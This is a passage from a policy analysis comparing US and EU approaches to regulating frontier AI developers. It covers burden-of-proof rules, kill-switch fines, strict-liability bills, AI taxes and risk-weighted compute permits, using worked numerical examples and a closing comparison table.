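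Other proposals would exclude more broadly. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to hold a public charter, and a company worth $1 billion or more would need a vote of Congress to get one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her proposal would also require approval before high-risk systems are released. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" permanently, WLRN reports, so a developer could not get permission to build it by showing that it is safe.

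### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. In the earlier threshold example, releasing a model has a benefit of 4 and does harm of 1 if the model is safe or 21 if it is dangerous. The regulator should therefore permit the release if the chance of danger is at most 15%. Suppose one law makes the government prove that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, and another makes the developer prove that it is at least 95% likely to be safe.

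| Best estimate of the chance of danger | Expected value of release | If the government must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4 | Released | Released |
| 10% | 1 | Released | Refused |
| 30% | −3 | Released | Refused |
| 60% | −9 | Refused | Refused |

The two laws give the same result when the estimated chance that a model is dangerous is below 5% or above 50%. Between those figures they give different results, and each is wrong about some models. Most estimates for a new kind of model might fall in this range, because nobody has enough evidence to show that it is dangerous or that it is safe.

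The word "imminent" raises the government's burden further. The developer in the section on liability had a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe, and releasing its model would have done more harm than good. A court might well decide that a 0.1% chance isn't an imminent risk, and under Anthropic's draft it would then have to let the model stay on the market. The FRONTIER Act uses similar words but lets the commerce secretary take a model offline without first winning in court, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until the government wins.

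Apart from caution, another good reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have most of the evidence. Requiring them to prove safety gives them a reason to run tests and show the results. If they are free to release a model until somebody proves it dangerous, they may prefer not to test it thoroughly. Reporting laws such as SB 53 reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a company can't report results from tests it didn't run.

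A review deadline can shift the burden from the developer to the agency. The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to deploy a model, but they could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticizes another framework with a similar default, arguing that it binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff to keep up. Under an approval rule without such a default, a staff shortage would instead keep safe models off the market.

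### When a fine becomes a price

A developer can treat a small enough fine as a charge. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company whose model earned $30 million a day in profit would still gain $10 million a day by leaving it on. The fine would also be a poor risk charge because it doesn't depend on how much harm the model does.

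A company might obey anyway, for fear of losing customers or provoking a harsher law. The FRONTIER Act's possible criminal penalties are also harder to treat as a business expense. But a law meant to exclude dangerous developers needs either penalties larger than anything they could gain or a way to shut down a model without their cooperation.

The Kill Switch Act also would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and only to incidents outside structured testing.

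### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill in July 2026 for states to adopt. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that frontier AI should be subject to the same strict liability as other extremely hazardous activities, which would not restrict what developers could release.

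Tsalidis's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, defines a catastrophe as 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would have to prove that a model caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent or the model defective. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted unexpectedly.

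The bill would count deaths, injuries and property damage together if they happened within 12 months. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count only harm from a single incident, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The difference could matter for a model that helps thousands of criminals steal a little each. If the property damage came to $900 million in a year, the bill wouldn't apply and victims would have to rely on existing law. At $1.1 billion, the developer would be strictly liable. A developer near the threshold would have a strong reason to prevent further losses, or to dispute that its model had caused the earlier ones.

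Unlike SB 53's compute threshold, the bill's applies to the developer. A single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company liable for all its models that could cause a catastrophe, including those trained with less compute. This avoids part of the problem with compute thresholds described earlier, but the bill doesn't cover a company that never crosses the threshold.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the bill would let victims collect the full amount from any of them. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill would exempt ordinary users, cloud providers and companies that build on someone else's model. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from any use of them or of models derived from them. Unlike a charge based on revenue, this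 liability would cover a developer that gives its model away.

The bill contains no requirement to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, so it leaves the problem of judgment-proof developers unsolved.

Other proposals would change liability less, or in the opposite direction. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Amodei would leave existing liability in place even for companies that follow the new safety rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would instead protect developers who opt into private certification from liability for their customers' misuse. Those developers would accept oversight in place of a charge, as in the audit menu described earlier.

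The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will extend strict liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must generally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. But if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult, and they can show that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers injuries and damage to individuals' property, so it wouldn't compensate a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into.

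### Taxes that don't measure danger

AI taxes have more political support than risk charges, but most current proposals don't charge companies for risk. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed having technology firms finance a fund for workers and infrastructure. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

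None of these payments would rise with the danger of a company's models. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites a proposal to tax data centers $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a training run that used 100 million kilowatt-hours would cost an extra $5.2 million whether the model was harmless or could help someone build a weapon. Developers would pay according to their energy use, which may be a sensible response to pollution or high electricity bills.

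Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are practical because governments already know how to collect and audit them, and that the revenue could pay for the experts AI regulators lack. Those experts would be useful under any of the bills above, particularly those that let a model through if its review is late. Congress can also pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, enough for reconciliation but short of the 60 votes that most other bills need. The president could still veto a bill passed either way.

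A risk charge may be less suited to reconciliation than an ordinary tax. Senators can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its real purpose. They might raise this objection to a charge so high that dangerous developers stayed out, because it would raise nothing from them.

Faivre and Cen list several arguments against taxes: harm is difficult to measure, companies may move or pass the cost on to customers, and taxes may slow innovation or be subject to political capture. They see taxes as an addition to other rules, and doubt that taxes suit harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy at all.

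*AI Cap-and-Trade* briefly suggests a deposit that would come closer to a risk charge. A developer would pay it in advance, or take out a loan, and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. With a deposit of 10, a developer with a 1% chance of causing a problem expects to lose 0.1, and one with a 20% chance expects to lose 2. The regulator doesn't need to know each developer's risk. However, developers have a reason to hide problems until the time is up, and the deposit can't exceed what a developer can raise. If C deposited the 500 it owned in the earlier example, it would expect to lose 5, which is no more than it would expect to pay in damages.

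### Risk-weighted compute permits

Christoph's February 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits that combine computing power, which is easy to count, with an estimate of danger. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them over some period. Developers would need tradable permits for these runs. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, lower for those with stronger safeguards and less risk of misuse.

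A developer's permits for a run cost

multiplier × units of compute × permit price.

Suppose a run needs ten units of compute and each permit costs 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the developer needs five permits and pays 5. With a multiplier of 3, it needs 30 permits and pays 30. If the run is worth 12 to the developer, any multiplier above 1.2 makes it unprofitable. The regulator can therefore exclude a developer by setting a high multiplier, without refusing it permission.

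With the right multipliers, the permits work like the ideal risk charge. Suppose A, B and C each need ten units, and evaluators give them multipliers of 0.2, 0.3 and 2. At a price of 1, they would pay 2, 3 and 20, which equal their expected harms, so A and B would go ahead and C would stay out.

But the multipliers are estimates of risk, so the plan depends on the measurement that regulators find hardest. The multipliers also make the cap a limit on weighted compute, so 100 permits cover 200 units of compute if every multiplier is 0.5, but only 33 if every multiplier is 3. If evaluators set every multiplier at half its correct value, developers could create twice as much risk without exceeding the cap.

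Progress in algorithms would weaken the permits even if the initial multipliers were right. If a year later C could train an equally dangerous model with a third of the compute, its bill would fall from 20 to about 6.7, and it would go ahead with the training. The regulator would have to triple C's multiplier to bring the bill back to 20.

Christoph concedes that compute isn't the same as harm, and that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold. In the EU's carbon market, governments issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, although emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. If an AI regulator issued 25 permits to developers A, B and C, they would have enough for every run and the price would fall to about zero, so C would train its model too.

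Enforcement would rely on random audits, which limits the price of a permit. If auditors catch 20% of violations and the penalty is 4 for each missing permit, no developer that cares only about money will pay more than 0.8 for a permit. C would still stay out, because it would expect to pay 16 in penalties if it trained its model without the 20 permits it needs. If the penalty were 2.5, C would expect to pay 10 and would train its model without permits.

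### A cap with a charge on top

A regulator that caps the total risk may set the cap at the wrong level. In the previous section, C could reduce its expected harm from 20 to 8 by spending 3 on safeguards. It would then need eight permits and could pay up to 1.125 for each. If the regulator has issued only five permits, B outbids C, and society loses a release worth 1 after all its costs.

The regulator can avoid this by selling extra permits at 1 each, the expected harm each permit represents. C then installs the safeguards, buys eight permits and keeps 1. Without the safeguards, it would need 20 permits, which would cost more than the run is worth.

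Marc Roberts and Michael Spence worked out a general version of this idea for pollution in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976). In their scheme, the regulator issues tradable permits, charges a fixed penalty for each unit of pollution beyond a firm's permits, and pays a subsidy, no larger than the penalty, for each permit a firm doesn't use. The penalty sets a maximum permit price and the subsidy sets a minimum. The scheme is the same as a tax if the two are equal, and the same as an ordinary cap if the subsidy is zero and the penalty is too high for anyone to pay. The best combination therefore does at least as well as a tax or a cap alone.

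The earlier example for Weitzman's comparison shows how it helps. A developer gains either 22 − q or 18 − q from one more unit of deployment at scale q, and that unit causes 3q of harm. A limit of five units gives average welfare of 50, and a charge of 15 per unit gives 46. If the regulator instead issues five permits, sells more at 16.5 each and buys back unused ones at 13.5, the developer deploys 5.5 units when its gains are high and 4.5 when they are low. Both amounts are ideal, and average welfare rises to 50.5.

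Letting developers pay to exceed the limit improves welfare only slightly, and it can do much worse than a firm limit if the regulator has badly misjudged demand. Suppose the developer's gain from one more unit is actually 30 − q. It buys enough permits to deploy 13.5 units, and welfare is 40.5, compared with 100 under a firm limit of five units. For a risk that could grow into a catastrophe, the regulator could sell extra permits up to a second limit that nobody can exceed at any price. Roberts and Spence similarly show that a regulator can follow a rising harm curve more closely by using several kinds of permit with different penalties.

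### The regimes side by side

The table describes the laws as they stand in December 2026 and the proposals in their latest reported form.

| Regime | What is measured | What happens to a developer judged too risky | Who proves what | Can it pay to proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute and revenue | It must report the risk but can release | The state proves that the developer broke a reporting rule or its own framework | It needs no permission; fines are small |
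| EU AI Act (in force) | Training compute, then an evaluation of the model | The Commission can have the model restricted or withdrawn | The developer argues against extra duties; the Commission justifies a restriction | No, though fines have a maximum |
| US export controls (used in June 2026) | No published measure | The government cuts off access | In practice, the developer satisfies the government | No |
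| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Training compute and spending, then independent assessments | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict the model | The government finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Independent tests of the model | It doesn't get approval | The developer qualifies for approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests against safety standards | The commerce secretary can block the model; the developer pays for unintended harm | The developer meets the standards; the government justifies an emergency order | No, and liability comes on top |
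| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October 2026) | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | A court can block the model | The government persuades the court | No |
| Strict-liability model bill | Actual catastrophic harm | It can release but pays afterwards | Victims prove that the model caused the harm, but not fault | Yes, up to what it owns |
| Current AI tax proposals | Company stock, electricity or other measures of size | Nothing changes, because the tax ignores danger | The tax authority establishes what the company owes | Yes |
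| Risk-weighted permits (proposal) | Compute multiplied by estimated risk | It needs more permits and may find the run unprofitable | Evaluators set the multiplier; the developer can lower it by showing better safeguards | Yes, if it can buy enough permits |
| Cap with a charge (Roberts and Spence) | Units of pollution, or of estimated risk for AI | It pays a penalty for each unit beyond its permits | The regulator measures the units and sets the penalty | Yes, unless there is a second, absolute limit |
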